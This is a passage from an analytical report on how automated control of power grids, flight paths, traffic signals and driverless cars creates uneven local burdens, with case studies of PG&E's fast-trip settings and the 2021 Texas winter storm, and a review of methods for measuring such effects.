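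Filling in the template also led the air traffic team to identify weak points in real-time oversight, which could fail because of heavy workload or because the controller and the supervisor were unclear about who was responsible for what. But the exercise was done on paper, so it gives no error rates or response times. It also describes a more automated control room than Carvell and colleagues found in practice, where current tools flag possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. Completing such a template gives a utility a list of things to test, but it doesn't show that the utility's oversight meets a legal standard such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

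The layers of oversight matter most for errors that look trivial one at a time. Suppose a grid program makes poor proposals on windy evenings. Each operator rejects two or three a month and thinks little of it. An engineer who reads the logs from every shift finds 40 similar rejections, replays them and traces them to a wind forecast that arrives an hour late. The compliance officer can then return the program to shadow running until the engineers have fixed the data feed and the program meets the written criteria again.

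## What counts as a local effect

A local effect is a change that automated control causes for the people of a particular place, compared with what would otherwise have happened there. The change can be a benefit or a burden. People can suffer even when there is no error for an overseer to catch, as when a relay opens exactly when its settings require and leaves a village without water. The place can be a street, a valley or the strip of land under a flight path, and its boundary usually follows the physical system. The same controller may therefore affect two neighbours quite differently if they are on different feeders.

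### Harm without a fault

Figures for a whole system can hide local effects. Suppose 100 districts each lose power for two hours a year, and a new controller cuts the average to 1.5 hours. One district might now lose power for 20 hours while the other 99 average about 1.3. The operator can truthfully report a 25 per cent improvement, although one district is without power for ten times as long as before.

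Records of malfunctions are not much better as a guide. In the emergency with two districts, the controller worked correctly when it cut off the northern district, but residents there still lost their lifts. A sensor can also fail without anyone outside the plant noticing. An operator who looks for local effects only in incident reports will miss those caused by the design, which tend to recur because the controller will do the same thing next time.

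Local effects also differ from the effects of automated decisions about individuals. When a bank's program refuses a loan, the decision is about a named applicant, who can ask for reasons and correct a wrong record. A feeder relay uses no information about the people it cuts off, so they have no record to correct. The remedy is usually a change to the equipment or the place, such as a different relay setting, an extra switch on the line or a battery at the clinic. The distinction is less clear where smart meters let a utility disconnect a single home.

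### Compared with what?

The size of a local effect, and whether it is a benefit or a burden, depends on what it is compared with. For example, drivers turning from a side street onto a busy main road might wait 90 seconds on average without traffic lights, and 40 seconds with old lights on a fixed timer. A new program that keeps the main road moving might raise the average to 60 seconds. If engineers capped the side street's wait, the average would fall to 45 seconds and the main road would slow only slightly.

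| Compared with | Average wait there | Effect of the new program on the side street |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 90 seconds | 30 seconds shorter |
| The older control | 40 seconds | 20 seconds longer |
| The best available alternative | 45 seconds | 15 seconds longer |

Comparing the program with no control shows whether traffic lights are worth having, which few people dispute. Comparing it with the older lights shows how the change affected residents, and this is the difference they will notice. The last comparison shows that the engineers could have avoided 15 of the 20 extra seconds.

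Residents have no automatic right to the older arrangement. Their street may have been quiet only because another one took the traffic, or the old equipment may have been wearing out. Comparison with the best alternative can be abused too, since a critic can always imagine a better controller. The alternative should therefore be one that somebody has run, or at least tested, at a cost the operator could afford. With that restriction, it is sensible to report the effect as a change from the older control and judge it against the best alternative. An operator who reports only one comparison has an incentive to choose the most flattering one.

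### Power lines that switch off at a touch

The choice of comparison matters a great deal in California, where Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) changed the settings on its power lines to prevent wildfires. Normally, if a branch brushes a line and falls off, automatic equipment restores power within seconds, and customers may notice only a flicker. But the fault can throw sparks into dry grass.

With "fast-trip" settings, the devices cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, an overview by the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company. The independent safety monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, gives a slightly longer usual time of nine cycles of the current, or 0.15 seconds, in its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The power then normally stays off until a crew has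 patrolled the line, so a contact that once caused a flicker can cause an outage of several hours.

Speed can also enlarge the area that loses power. Engineers usually set a short delay on devices near the substation so that the device closest to the fault opens first and cuts off the fewest people. If they shorten those delays without coordinating the devices, a larger section of the line can lose power.

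PG&E introduced the settings on 28 July 2021 on 11,500 miles of line, about 45 per cent of its overhead distribution lines in districts with a high fire threat. It was reacting to a summer of severe fires, and PG&E (2021) admitted to CPUC that it had not analysed the likely effect on reliability beforehand. By 2026 the settings covered 46,000 miles and about 2 million customers. (A customer is an account, so the number of people is higher.)

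### Two measures of fewer fires

In the same reply to CPUC, PG&E reported 80 per cent fewer ignitions on the circuits with the new settings between 28 July and 17 October 2021 than the average for the previous three years. It counted the fires it had to report to the regulator, which are those that spread more than a metre. The figure covers less than twelve weeks, and PG&E mentioned no adjustment for the weather.

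PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025), a leaflet for customers, gives a reduction of 65 per cent for 2024 compared with the 2018 to 2020 average. This figure covers only conditions in which a destructive fire was more likely, rated 3 or above on the company's five-step scale. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) adds that the figure is adjusted for differences in weather. The earlier figure of 80 per cent also uses a baseline from 2018 to 2020, but it covers different lines and different kinds of days, so the drop from 80 to 65 does not show that the settings became less effective. The 65 per cent figure is the better guide because it covers far more line and is adjusted for weather.

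PG&E calculated both figures, and the monitor does not normally verify the company's data. PG&E was also trimming trees and replacing equipment in the same districts, so the settings may not be the only reason for any improvement. Still, ignitions in the high-threat districts in the first seven months of 2025 were 41 per cent below their five-year average for those months, while the number elsewhere was unchanged. Mild weather statewide would not easily explain that difference. In the three years to the end of 2025, fires from PG&E's equipment killed nobody and destroyed no buildings.

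Many of the people who lose power also gain protection from fire. But a fire that starts on one power line can burn a town served by another, so the outages also protect people who keep their power.

### Nineteen outages in four months

From late July to early November 2021, the fast-trip settings led to nearly 600 outages that affected more than 650,000 customers, according to the California State Auditor (2022). Customers lost power for more than 17.5 hours on average. PG&E wrote that most of the outages lasted less than eight hours, which is consistent with that average if a minority lasted for days.

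Some circuits had far more outages than others. About a third of the 170 circuits had one outage or none by early November. Pioneer Community Energy's *Motion for Consideration of Fast Trip Program Rules in the De-Energization Rulemaking* (2022), joined by other community energy suppliers and an association of rural counties, lists 46 circuits with five or more outages. One circuit, Camp Evers 2105, lost power 19 times in four months. In El Dorado County, an elementary school lost eight days of teaching.

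The comparison matters in some of the worst cases. Pioneer's motion includes an outage in El Dorado County that lasted from 17 to 29 August 2021. The Caldor Fire was burning there at the time, so the fast-trip settings may not explain all twelve days.

Later outages were much shorter. The monitor's 2025 report gives figures for January to July of each year, from which it is possible to calculate the total time customers spent without power:

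| January to July | Outages | Customers affected, counting repeats | Average duration | Customer-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 964 | 852,179 | 181 minutes | 2.6 million |
| 2023 | 731 | 689,082 | 204 minutes | 2.3 million |
| 2024 | 1,108 | 925,215 | 156 minutes | 2.4 million |
| 2025 | 1,186 | 925,505 | 141 minutes | 2.2 million |

PG&E shortened the outages by improving its patrols and installing switches that divide lines into smaller sections. The outage rate was the same in 2022 and 2025, at 3.9 per 10,000 mile-days (a mile-day is one mile of line with the settings active for one day). The total number of outages rose mainly because the fire season started earlier in 2025 and the settings were active for longer.

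These counts are larger than the local effect because they include outages that would have happened under any settings, such as when a tree brings down a line, as PG&E points out to its customers. The local effect is the outages that would otherwise have been a flicker, plus the extra customers affected and extra hours without power in the other outages. Separating this effect from the totals is difficult, partly because PG&E did not identify a cause for about a third of the outages in early 2025.

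The company's overall reliability figures cannot settle the question either. PG&E customers spent an average of 96 minutes without power in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, excluding days with major events. Filsinger Energy Partners attributes the increase to the fast-trip settings, planned shutoffs in dangerous weather, and a shift of investment from reliability to fire prevention.

### How much of the burden was avoidable

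A good part of the burden in 2021 seems to have been unnecessary compared with the best available alternative. PG&E replaced its crude initial settings with ones engineered for each circuit. By its own account, this returned the average size and duration of outages to their earlier levels within about three months, but not their frequency. PG&E also understood at the time that California's other big utilities used such settings mainly on days of high fire danger, while it kept its own on during the fire season. Before 2025, roughly a third of its circuits, all inland, stayed on the fast settings for the whole peak season once the first dangerous day had triggered them. PG&E has since switched them on and off as conditions change.

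Covered power lines would prevent many faults. The State Auditor estimated that covering lines would cost about $700,000 a mile, or $28 billion for the nearly 40,000 miles of bare line in the state's riskier areas. No utility could have done that in one summer, so covering lines is not a fair comparison for the whole network in 2021, but it is much more realistic for a single circuit that loses power 19 times.

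PG&E is now testing even faster settings on ten circuits, where devices are to cut the power in four cycles, about 0.07 seconds, when the fire danger is very high in 2026. The company bases its case on 20 ignitions in such conditions over four years, 11 of them on lines where the device waited more than 60 milliseconds. That is thin evidence, but the physics supports faster settings, because a shorter fault releases less energy. PG&E expects the change could make outages worse and is adding sensors to help crews find faults sooner.

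### Medical devices and wells

An outage that is a nuisance for one household can be an emergency for its neighbor. In September 2021, a circuit near Placerville lost power for nearly a day. PG&E's records listed 231 of the circuit's 3,005 customers on medical baseline, a discount scheme for people with medical needs, and 171 on life support. By November, outages under the new settings had affected 13,914 medical baseline customers, about two-thirds of those on the 170 circuits.

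A planned shutoff gives people time to charge a battery or leave, but a fault comes without warning. PG&E had designed its backup-power schemes for planned shutoffs, and 17 per cent of the affected medical customers did not qualify. Only 14 per cent had used one of the schemes by the end of September 2021. PG&E later gave batteries to some customers with repeated outages, including 1,446 in 2024. It also acknowledges that medical baseline is an imperfect proxy, since it includes people who do not need electricity to stay alive, and some who do may never have enrolled.

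Households with electric well pumps lose their water when the power goes out. Pioneer Community Energy cites a press report of a 71-year-old widow in the Santa Cruz Mountains who had to carry buckets of water to her home. It also quotes an average cost of 7 cents a minute for a residential customer, or about $42 for a ten-hour outage. That may be reasonable for a household that loses only refrigeration, but it is a very poor measure of what happened to her.

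Nobody knows how many such households these lines serve. In 2021 PG&E told the CPUC that it had no general record of customers who depend on wells and could identify only those who had applied for a generator rebate because they relied on a well. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), filed in August, gives the same explanation.

Outages can lead to fires. According to a local news report in Pioneer's motion, a customer in Butte County started a fire in October 2021 while trying to run a generator during an outage. PG&E's ignition figures would not include that fire because they cover only fires involving its own equipment.

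### What the regulators required

Three months after the settings took effect, the president of the regulator wrote to PG&E's chief executive, accepting that preventing fires was critical but accusing the company of acting with "little forethought" about its customers (CPUC, 2021). The letter required PG&E to submit monthly reports on every fast-trip outage, giving its length, its cause and the number of medical baseline customers, people dependent on electricity for life functions, well users, schools and hospitals affected. PG&E also had to track the program's costs separately.

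California required utilities to identify circuits that they often shut off to prevent fires and to plan how to reduce the need for these shutoffs. The state's Energy Safety Office interpreted the requirement as covering only planned shutoffs. The State Auditor recommended that the legislature extend it to fast-trip outages, since both are meant to prevent fires from dangers such as a branch on a line.

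Pioneer and its partners argued more broadly that a utility's duty to provide safe and reliable power is the same whether a person or a device switches the power off, so CPUC should adopt rules for fast-trip outages like those for planned ones. They did not oppose the settings, and some of them represented places that utility fires had devastated. Their argument is persuasive for rules on matters such as backup power and support for people with medical needs, but a rule on advance notice could not be carried over in the same way.

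The latest requirements, in CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026), are more specific. From 2027, the three big utilities must report fast-trip outages separately. For each outage, they must give the start and end times and count the medical baseline customers, essential services, and people with disabilities or other particular needs. They must also explain whether changes in the settings contributed to trends on circuits with repeated interruptions. These reporting rules do not limit how often a circuit may lose power, and they do not require utilities to count well users for each outage.

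### Flight paths over Phoenix

Automated control can also burden a place by concentrating a nuisance that used to be spread out. Until September 2014, air traffic controllers gave many aircraft leaving Phoenix Sky Harbor airport individual headings, so the aircraft fanned out over a wide area. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then introduced routes based on satellite navigation, which flight computers can follow precisely. Such routes can save fuel and reduce controllers' workload, but they send one aircraft after another over the same houses.

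If 200 departures a day are spread evenly over ten neighbourhoods, each gets 20. If they all follow one track, nine neighbourhoods become quiet and the tenth gets all 200. The number of flights has not changed and most people are better off, so a simple count of winners and losers would make the new route look better, even if the people under it can no longer sleep.

The FAA had concluded that the Phoenix routes would have no significant environmental effect. The city and several historic neighbourhoods sued, and in *City of Phoenix v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the FAA's approval was arbitrary. The court noted that the change would increase air traffic over some historic neighbourhoods and parks by 300 per cent. In 2018 the FAA moved the westbound departures back to roughly their old paths. This reversal also had local effects, because it relieved the people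 under the new routes but returned some of the noise to people who had enjoyed three and a half quieter years.

### Traffic on someone else's street

Displacement moves a burden to a place that did not have it before. Suppose a main road carries 1,500 cars an hour and a nearby residential street carries 50. A new signal program makes it easier to turn off the main road, and 300 drivers an hour start using the street as a shortcut. Traffic on the main road falls by a fifth, but the street now carries seven times as many cars as before. Engineers who evaluated the program only on the main road would miss this increase and judge the program a success.

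When the program changes the waiting times, drivers move to that street without being directed there. This makes displacement easy to overlook and to deny, because each driver chose the route. But the engineers could have foreseen those choices, and they can usually change them by changing the signals.

A burden can also move in time. If the water company fills its tank at night because electricity is cheaper, it pumps the same amount of water for less money, but the pumps make their noise while the neighbours are trying to sleep.

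### Fewer crashes and a blocked freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a strong overall record can coexist with a local problem. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Its cars had been involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but only a very large error would erase that difference.

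On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to run on city streets.

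Injury crashes are the wrong measure for this kind of problem, because a car that blocks a lane or enters a work zone may delay an ambulance or endanger a road crew without hitting anything. The cars that stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco obstructed other people without crashing. Passengers get a safer ride, but much of the harm from an obstruction falls on people who never chose to use the service.

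The comparison with human drivers also assumes that a person would otherwise have driven the same trip. That is about right for a passenger who would have taken a conventional taxi. But if the passenger would have taken a train, the driverless car adds traffic for the people who live along the route, whatever its crash rate.

The freeway ban has local effects too. If human drivers take over the trips and crash more often than Waymo's cars would, more people may be injured on those roads. California's regulators cannot tell whether that is likely from an average over all the roads Waymo uses, because freeway driving has different dangers from city driving. They would need crash and obstruction rates for freeways alone, and would have to compare the ban with narrower options, such as keeping the cars away from active work zones.

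## Measuring local effects

Suppose a city has two districts. District A has 80,000 electricity customers, District B has 20,000, and each customer loses one hour of power a year. The utility then installs a controller that tries to keep as many customers supplied as possible when power is short. A's feeders serve more homes each, so the controller usually cuts off B's. Customers in A now lose half an hour a year and customers in B lose two hours. The average is

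(80,000 × 0.5 + 20,000 × 2) / 100,000 = 0.8 hours

The utility can report a 20 per cent improvement even though B's losses have doubled. Suppose also that 1 per cent of A's customers (800 people) and 5 per cent of B's (1,000 people) rely on medical devices at home.

| Customer-hours lost in a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Customers in B | 20,000 | 40,000 |
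| Customers who rely on medical devices | 1,800 | 2,400 |

The top row requires only a count of outages. For the other two rows, the utility has to know who depends on each feeder, and to attribute the change to the controller, it also has to know what would have happened without the controller.

### Mapping who is exposed

To build an exposure map, engineers list every feeder, valve or traffic signal that the controller can switch, trace which addresses depend on each, and add what they know about the people there. For electricity, that includes who uses oxygen concentrators, infusion pumps and mobility devices, which *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* lists as equipment people need for their health.

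Outsiders rarely have the utility's address list, so they work from published outage maps. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) used the map of DTE Energy, Detroit's electricity company, which updates every 15 minutes. It overlaid about 14 months of outages on census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, and allocated the affected customers by how the shapes overlapped. If an outage affects 600 customers and two-thirds of its area lies in one tract, a simple split by area assigns 400 of them to that tract. That estimate is far too high if the two-thirds is mostly a park.

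Counting customers instead of people also distorts measures of local effects, because a block of 200 flats with a single grid connection counts once, the same as a bungalow.

### A record from before the change

Outages vary widely with the weather, so a baseline should cover several years. *A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages* (Bhattacharyya and Hastak, 2023) covers almost five years of data on 36 ZIP codes served by one company in the American Midwest. It totals the outages, the customers affected and the time without power in each ZIP code, adjusted for population density. The ZIP codes fell into five groups with significantly different outage records. A utility that compiles these figures before it changes anything will know which places are already worst off.

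This record is hard to build afterwards, because public outage maps show current outages and the old figures are often lost. In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) could not get direct outage records for Houston after a storm. They had better data for a hurricane in Louisiana later the same year because they had copied figures from the power company's website every hour from 8 a.m. to midnight for the first six days.

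The baseline should give the start and end of each outage at each connection, because total customer-hours don't show how long each customer was without power. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing bias in measuring power outage exposure with simulations* that 1,000 customer-hours can mean 100 customers without power for ten hours or 1,000 customers for one. District B's extra loss is ambiguous in the same way. If a ventilator's battery lasts 90 minutes, a single two-hour cut is dangerous, but eight 15-minute cuts probably are not.

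McBrien and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers misjudge how long an outage must last to do harm. They simulated hospital admissions for 100 counties with a known effect, then tried to estimate it. When only outages of 12 hours or more did harm but the analysis counted all those over eight hours, it underestimated the effect by about 65 per cent on average, because it included harmless outages. When harm began at four hours but the analysis counted only outages over eight, the average error was about 7 per cent. If the threshold is unknown, it seems safer to set it too high than too low, and better still to report results for several thresholds.

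### Replaying old emergencies

Before installing the controller, the utility can test it on past shortages. Engineers feed it the measurements from each shortage, note which feeders it would have cut and for how long, and compare this with what happened. In the two-district city, a replay of five years of shortages would have shown in advance that B's losses would double. The engineers have to total the results by feeder, because the average can improve even when some feeders lose more power.

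A replay can also test a rule meant to help disadvantaged places. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (2024) simulated power shutoffs and buried lines on an artificial but detailed model of the Texas transmission network. It tested policies modelled on Justice40, a US federal initiative meant to direct 40 per cent of the benefits of certain investments to disadvantaged communities. In the simulation, such policies could fail to protect some communities with a high wildfire risk. The paper suggests this was probably because information is lost when planners combine many people into one area and many problems into one vulnerability score. For example, a district with a low overall vulnerability score can include a street where people on oxygen live beside dry forest.

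Past records have biases of their own. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) examined repair requests and electricity use in Tallahassee, Florida, in 2018. Areas that filed ten requests or fewer had outages about 34 per cent longer than areas that filed more, and poorer areas tended to wait longer. Fewer requests need not mean less damage, since people may not know how to report an outage or may expect no response. A program that uses those requests to learn where to send crews would probably treat areas with few requests as undamaged, and its choices would look correct in a replay that measured damage by the same requests.

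A replay also assumes that the rest of the world stays as it was. This is reasonable for a relay that opens in half a second, but much less reasonable for traffic signals, because drivers change their routes in response. Engineers then need a model of the drivers too.

### Before and after, with and without

Once the controller is running, the utility can compare places that have it with places that don't. Suppose a district with the new controller went from 4 hours of outages a year to 5, while a similar district that kept the old one went from 3 hours to 3.6. It was a stormy year, so both got worse. The method called difference in differences subtracts the change in the comparison district from the change in the other:

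effect = (N₁ − N₀) − (C₁ − C₀) = (5 − 4) − (3.6 − 3) = 0.4 hours

N is the district with the new controller, C is the comparison district, and 0 and 1 mark the years before and after the change. An evaluator who looked only at district N would have blamed the controller for a full hour. One who compared the two districts only in the later year would have blamed it for 1.4 hours, including an hour's difference that existed before the change.

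The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that outages in both districts would have changed by the same amount if nobody had installed the controller. The districts can start from different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controller, so analysts compare the districts' trends in earlier years. If outages in the district with the controller had already been growing by 0.3 hours a year more than in the other, analysts can attribute only about 0.1 of the 0.4 hours to the controller. Five years of parallel trends make the assumption more plausible, but something else, such as the tree-trimming budget, may have changed in the sixth.

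The assumption is particularly doubtful when a utility deliberately chooses where to install the controller first. If it picks places where last year was unusually bad, they will probably improve anyway. PG&E's fast-trip settings reached some lines before others, which suits this method, except that the company began where the fire threat was high. A utility can avoid this problem by choosing at random. If it has 200 similar feeders and equipment for 100 this year, it can draw lots to decide which go first and use the rest as the comparison. It also needs that many feeders, because with only one district in each group, a single fallen tree could account for the whole 0.4 hours.

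### What a meter doesn't record

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri brought record cold to Texas. Power stations and gas supplies froze just as people turned up their heating. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. Cuts that were supposed to rotate lasted for days in many places, and more than 4.5 million customers lost power. The official death toll was 246.

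Even perfect meter data would have missed much of the harm, because a meter shows only whether a home has electricity. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness's *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023) reports that 49 per cent of Texans lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. Of those who stayed at home without power, 26 per cent used a gas oven or cooktop for heat and 8 per cent used a grill or smoker indoors. More than 1,400 people sought emergency care for carbon monoxide poisoning, and 42 per cent of them were children. Black, Hispanic and Asian residents made up 57 per cent of the population but 72 per cent of the poisonings.

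*Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) studied individual households through a 35-minute telephone survey, conducted in English and Spanish across eight Texas metropolitan areas. The analysis covered 753 households and adjusted for income, housing, the severity of the cold and other factors.

| Average hours without service, after adjustment | Longer | Shorter |
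|---|---|---|
| Power | Black householders: 58.6 | White householders: 34.8 |
| Power | With children: 45.7 | Without children: 34.3 |
| Power | Renters: 41.4 | Owners: 32.1 |
| Water | Black householders: 57.0 | White householders: 31.6 |

Household income made no significant difference. The result for renters is less certain than the others because it was not statistically significant in some of the researchers' checks. The interviews took place five months after the storm, so people may have misremembered the hours. About half of the eligible people contacted did not complete the survey, and it could not include anyone who had died.

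Surveys suit harms that researchers already know to ask about, but open interviews are better for finding other harms. A utility could start with 20 long interviews with people served by the worst-hit feeders and use their answers to write the questionnaire.

### Reading a blackout from orbit

A survey of 753 households is too small to map a whole state, and public outage figures for Texas are available only by county, which may hold millions of people. Several groups therefore used images from a satellite that photographs the Earth's lights every night.

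The most thorough statewide study is by Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*. They wanted results for census block groups, which in Texas typically have fewer than 2,000 residents. Each pixel of the images covers a square about 450 metres across. The processing went roughly like this:

1. They collected 397 nightly images from January 2020 to January 2021 as a baseline, and four from the nights of 15 to 18 February 2021.
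2. They removed cloudy pixels, brightly moonlit nights, places where nobody lives and, from the baseline, freak readings. Clouds covered between 37 and 68 per cent of the pixels on each storm night.
3. They averaged what was left of the storm nights, to fill some of the gaps.
4. They corrected for snow. It reflects so much light that Texas looked twice as bright as usual in the middle of a blackout.
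5. They compared each pixel with its own past.

The comparison uses a z-score:

z = (brightness in the storm − usual brightness) / usual variation

The usual variation is the standard deviation across the baseline nights. If a pixel normally measures 20 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and drops to 11 in the storm, its z-score is (11 − 20) / 5 = −1.8. Shah and colleagues counted a pixel as blacked out if its z-score was −1.6 or below. They tried 16 thresholds and kept the one that best matched the utilities' county totals.

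They then checked the map against data they had not used to set the threshold. In Austin, their estimates for each ZIP code closely followed the power company's figures (correlation 0.94). In Houston, a private network of more than 10,000 voltage sensors showed which square kilometres had outages. Of the squares the satellite method marked as dark, 89 per cent had outages, but the method missed about 27 per cent of the squares that had one.

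The errors were not related to race or income when the researchers compared counties. This is only partly reassuring, because the study's conclusions concern differences between much smaller areas, and errors in those areas could cancel out within a county.

### From four times to less than twice

The best-known figure comes from an earlier study that used the same kind of images. *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 14 April 2021), written for The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the work, estimated that 47 per cent of people lost power in areas with many minority residents, more than four times the 10 to 11 per cent in mostly white areas. Income seemed to make little difference.

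Shah worked on both studies. In the later one, the comparable shares are 33 per cent and 18 to 19 per cent, a ratio of about 1.8. Both studies covered the same storm, so the difference must come from how the researchers processed the images and grouped the areas. The earlier study took its baseline from six monthly averages, which hide normal variation from night to night. A dim night could therefore be mistaken for an outage, and the researchers acknowledged some false positives. They corrected for snow by dividing every pixel in a county by the same number. Their county totals had a correlation of only 0.57 with the utilities' figures, compared with 0.84 in the later study. The earlier estimate of four times was reasonable to publish two months after the disaster, but it is a poor figure to quote now.

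The main result of the 2023 paper is a range of 1.5 to 3 times, because the racial gap in outages depends on income. Shah and colleagues used regression, which estimates the influence of each factor while holding the others constant, and some of their models compared areas only with others in the same county. In poor areas, race made little difference to the predicted chance of an outage. In the wealthiest areas, the predicted chance was 30 to 35 per cent where most residents were white and 70 to 80 per cent where most belonged to minorities.

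Higher income went with a higher chance of losing power, mainly in minority areas, and wealthy minority neighbourhoods were the worst affected. Few people would have guessed this, and I would not build a theory on it. Before any adjustment, 22 to 24 per cent of people lost power at every income level. The income effect appears only in the models, so it depends on what the researchers put into them.

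*Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri* (Xu, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) uses Black Marble, a series of NASA night images with the moonlight already removed. It covers the urban parts of 126 Texas counties on the night of 16 February, when the sky was mostly clear. The researchers also corrected for viewing angle and snow. A street looks different from overhead than from the side, so they estimated how bright each pixel should look from that night's angle. To measure the effect of snow, they looked at places with snow but few outages, where any extra brightness was probably reflection.

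They counted a pixel as dark if its light fell below 26 per cent of normal. This cut-off comes from the paper's equation, although the abstract describes a reduction *by* 26 per cent. The best threshold explained only 42 per cent of the variation in the utilities' county figures, and would have explained 30 per cent without the corrections.

Areas with more Latino residents tended to have more outages. The correlation was 0.33 across counties but only 0.08 across 4,182 census tracts, so the Latino share accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between tracts. With that many tracts, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. Median income had no significant relationship with outages at either scale.

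### One county, one clear night

Researchers who looked only at Harris County, which includes Houston, disagree even more. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the disparate impacts of the 2021 Texas winter storm*, compared Black Marble images from 7 and 16 February. They found no significant difference by race, and the richest fifth of tracts lost the most light. Clouds left almost no usable pixels on the other three nights of the blackout, so the result describes a single night at about 1 a.m. If the cuts were rotating, an image taken six hours later might have shown different districts in the dark.

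*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used mobile phone activity in the same county and found that poorer and minority areas had more extensive and longer outages. Phone data have the advantage of covering several days. But phones can run on batteries during an outage, and people take them along when they go to stay with relatives, so less activity in a tract may mean that its residents left.

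Coleman and colleagues also used phone activity. They found no significant difference between social groups across all the county's tracts. In tracts where activity had dropped by at least 70 per cent, the poorest quarter took about three days longer to recover. This difference may well be real, but the researchers chose the subset after finding no significant difference in the full data, so it needs confirmation from another event.

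How a study defines recovery can reverse its result. *Spatial Patterns of Post-Storm Recovery Revealed by Nighttime Lights* (2026) counted a Harris County tract as recovered once its lights had stayed at 90 per cent of normal for three days. On that definition, more vulnerable tracts recovered slightly sooner than less vulnerable ones, but they recovered later when the study required a longer run of normal nights.

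| Study | Data | Race or ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | Night lights, whole state | Minority areas over four times as likely to lose power | Little relation |
| Shah and colleagues | Night lights, whole state | 1.5 to 3 times as likely | Richer areas more likely, after adjustment |
| Xu and colleagues | Night lights, 126 counties, one night | Slightly more outages in Latino areas | No significant relation |
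| Zhou and colleagues | Night lights, Harris County, one night | No significant relation | Richer tracts lost more light |
| Lee and colleagues | Phone activity, Harris County | Minority areas worse off | Poorer areas worse off |
| Grineski and colleagues | Survey, eight metropolitan areas | Black households out for about 24 hours longer | No significant relation |

Most of these studies suggest that minority residents had a worse experience. Because the studies rely on data with different weaknesses, I think this is probably true for the state as a whole. The size of the gap is much less certain, and the studies do not agree on income.

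### Damage or decision?

The satellite images cannot show why a neighbourhood was dark. A utility may have cut the power on ERCOT's orders, ice may have brought down the line, or the residents may have left and the shops closed. An area can also look lit during an outage. In E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, a campaigner describes visiting Manchester, a mostly Latino neighbourhood of Houston, where the whole community was in the dark but flaring at the refinery lit the road. A satellite could easily have recorded that pixel as normally lit.

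Statistics don't remove the difficulty. In one of Shah and colleagues' models, areas on ERCOT's grid had roughly three times the odds of an outage, but when the researchers compared areas only within the same county, those on the grid had odds about 35 per cent lower. The higher odds in the first comparison are therefore not clear evidence that ordered cuts did the damage. Something that differed between counties was affecting the result, and the researchers could not tell whether it was weak power lines, the location of failed power stations or how utilities shared out the cuts. Jay Taneja, a co-author of the first analysis, likewise said in UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out* (2021) that it does not show why the differences arose.

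The protection of critical facilities may contribute to the gap, but its effect is too small to explain it. Texas law gives priority to areas with hospitals, police stations or water plants, and homes near them may keep their power too. This neutral rule would produce an unequal result if minority areas had fewer such facilities, and Carvallo and colleagues found fewer per person in poor and middle-income minority areas. But in Shah and colleagues' models, having such a facility lowered an area's odds of an outage by only 16 per cent.

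Coleman and colleagues tried to compare the effects of deliberate power cuts and storm damage, using Houston's blackout for the first and Louisiana's after Hurricane Ida for the second. On one index of inequality, Houston's outages were between 3 and 20 per cent more unequal than Louisiana's. On another, Houston fell between coastal Louisiana and the areas further inland. They measured Houston's outages by phone activity in census tracts and Louisiana's by the power company's figures for ZIP codes, so even a consistent difference could have come from the way the outages were measured. Damage may also have caused some of Houston's outages.

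Utilities' switching logs could separate the causes, because they show when each breaker opened and whether an operator, an automatic relay or a fault opened it. Researchers could then ask whether the deliberate cuts alone fell more heavily on some neighbourhoods, and whether the circuits were exempt, on a list or simply convenient to cut. RESET Lab's *Evaluating utility responses and community impacts* partly addressed these questions for Austin by combining satellite images with records of past electricity demand, and the project also included interviews with utilities across Texas about their decisions. A regulator that wants to judge an automatic load-shedding scheme should require the logs from the start, so that researchers don't have to infer the scheme's behaviour from satellite images.

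### Areas that are too large

Data for large areas can hide a local effect or make it appear reversed. In *Equitable Community Resilience*, Nejat, Solitare and colleagues studied the last stage of the recovery in Texas by county and found that richer counties got their power back faster. By noon on 20 February, utilities had reconnected more than 99.6 per cent of affected households in Collin County, which has the state's highest median income, but under 48 per cent in Nacogdoches County, which has one of the lowest.

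Shah and colleagues found higher odds of an outage in richer areas within a county. This does not contradict the other study, which measured how soon power returned, not whether it failed. A rich county can recover quickly even if some of its richer neighbourhoods suffer most from outages. A regulator who saw only the county figures might therefore send help to the wrong neighbourhoods.

An area can also be too small to measure reliably. In a dense city, a block group may contain only a few satellite pixels, so one misclassified pixel changes its result a great deal. For a controller that switches feeders, the feeder is usually the right unit, and analysts can combine feeders later if the numbers are too small.

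### Missing data

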